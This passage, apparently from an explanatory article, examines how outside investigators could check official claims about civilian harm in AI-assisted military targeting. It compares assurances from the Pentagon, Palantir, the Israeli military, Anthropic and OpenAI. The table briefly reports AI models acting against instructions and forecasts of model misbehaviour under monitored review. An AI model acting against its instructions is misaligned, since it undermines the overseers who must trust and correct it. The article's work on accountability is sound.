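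In practice, investigators may not be able to check every strike. Khan's team could fully check only 35 of 60 sites. At that rate, investigators could check 58 of 100 selected strikes, and the upper limit would rise to 5 per cent, or higher if the inaccessible sites were the worst ones. If they could check all 100 and found one harmful strike, the limit would be about 4.7 per cent, even though one in 100 is close to what the official had claimed. During a war such as the one in Iran, outsiders might not be able to visit any sites.

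The work is feasible once fighting stops, as Khan and Gopal showed in Iraq without access to the full list of strikes. With AI, however, a result applies only to the software and settings in use at the time. If a new version proposes more targets, or commanders lower the score at which someone becomes a target, the outsiders need a new sample.

### What an assurance has to contain

The calculation works only if the official supplies certain information, most basically a stated rate. Nobody can check a promise to "minimize" harm, because any number of deaths is compatible with it.

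The rate also needs a denominator, the total it is a share of. If ten attacks in a campaign harm civilians, that is 1 per cent of 1,000 weapons dropped but 2.5 per cent of 400 targets attacked. The denominator must include every strike, because the sample is useless if the military has left out doubtful ones.

Outside access makes the random check possible. Investigators need to choose the sample themselves and either visit the sites or interview people who lived there. If the attacker can remove findings, as Anthropic could remove METR's, the investigators should at least be free to disclose how much was removed.

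The last requirement is a published error history, which shows how sceptical to be of a new claim before anyone has checked it. If a ministry's earlier claims had typically been wrong by a factor of 1.5, a listener could reasonably read its "one in 100" as one or two in 100. Without that history, the only guide is the record of past wars, in which the errors were much larger.

| Assurance | Stated rate | Denominator | Outside access | Published error history |
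|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon: people approve the targets AI helps to find | None | None | None to Maven's records | Annual casualty report, with no separate figures for AI |
| Palantir: software can flag civilians near a target | None | None | Public demonstration | None known |
| Israeli military: analysts make the final decision | None | None | None to targeting records | None for its AI systems |
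| Anthropic: low risk of models acting against instructions | "Low", with no number | 481 million transcripts, for one kind of incident | METR, with redactions in some reviews | Four incidents |
| OpenAI: forecasts of how often a model will misbehave | Yes | About 1.3 million conversations | None known for this test | Median error of 1.5 times |

The Pentagon could fill in much of its row without revealing target secrets. It could publish the number of strikes in which Maven proposed or ranked the target, the number in which it did not, and the confirmed and alleged civilian deaths in each group. Those figures would still depend on the military's own assessments, and investigators would need the coordinates of a random sample of strikes to test them.
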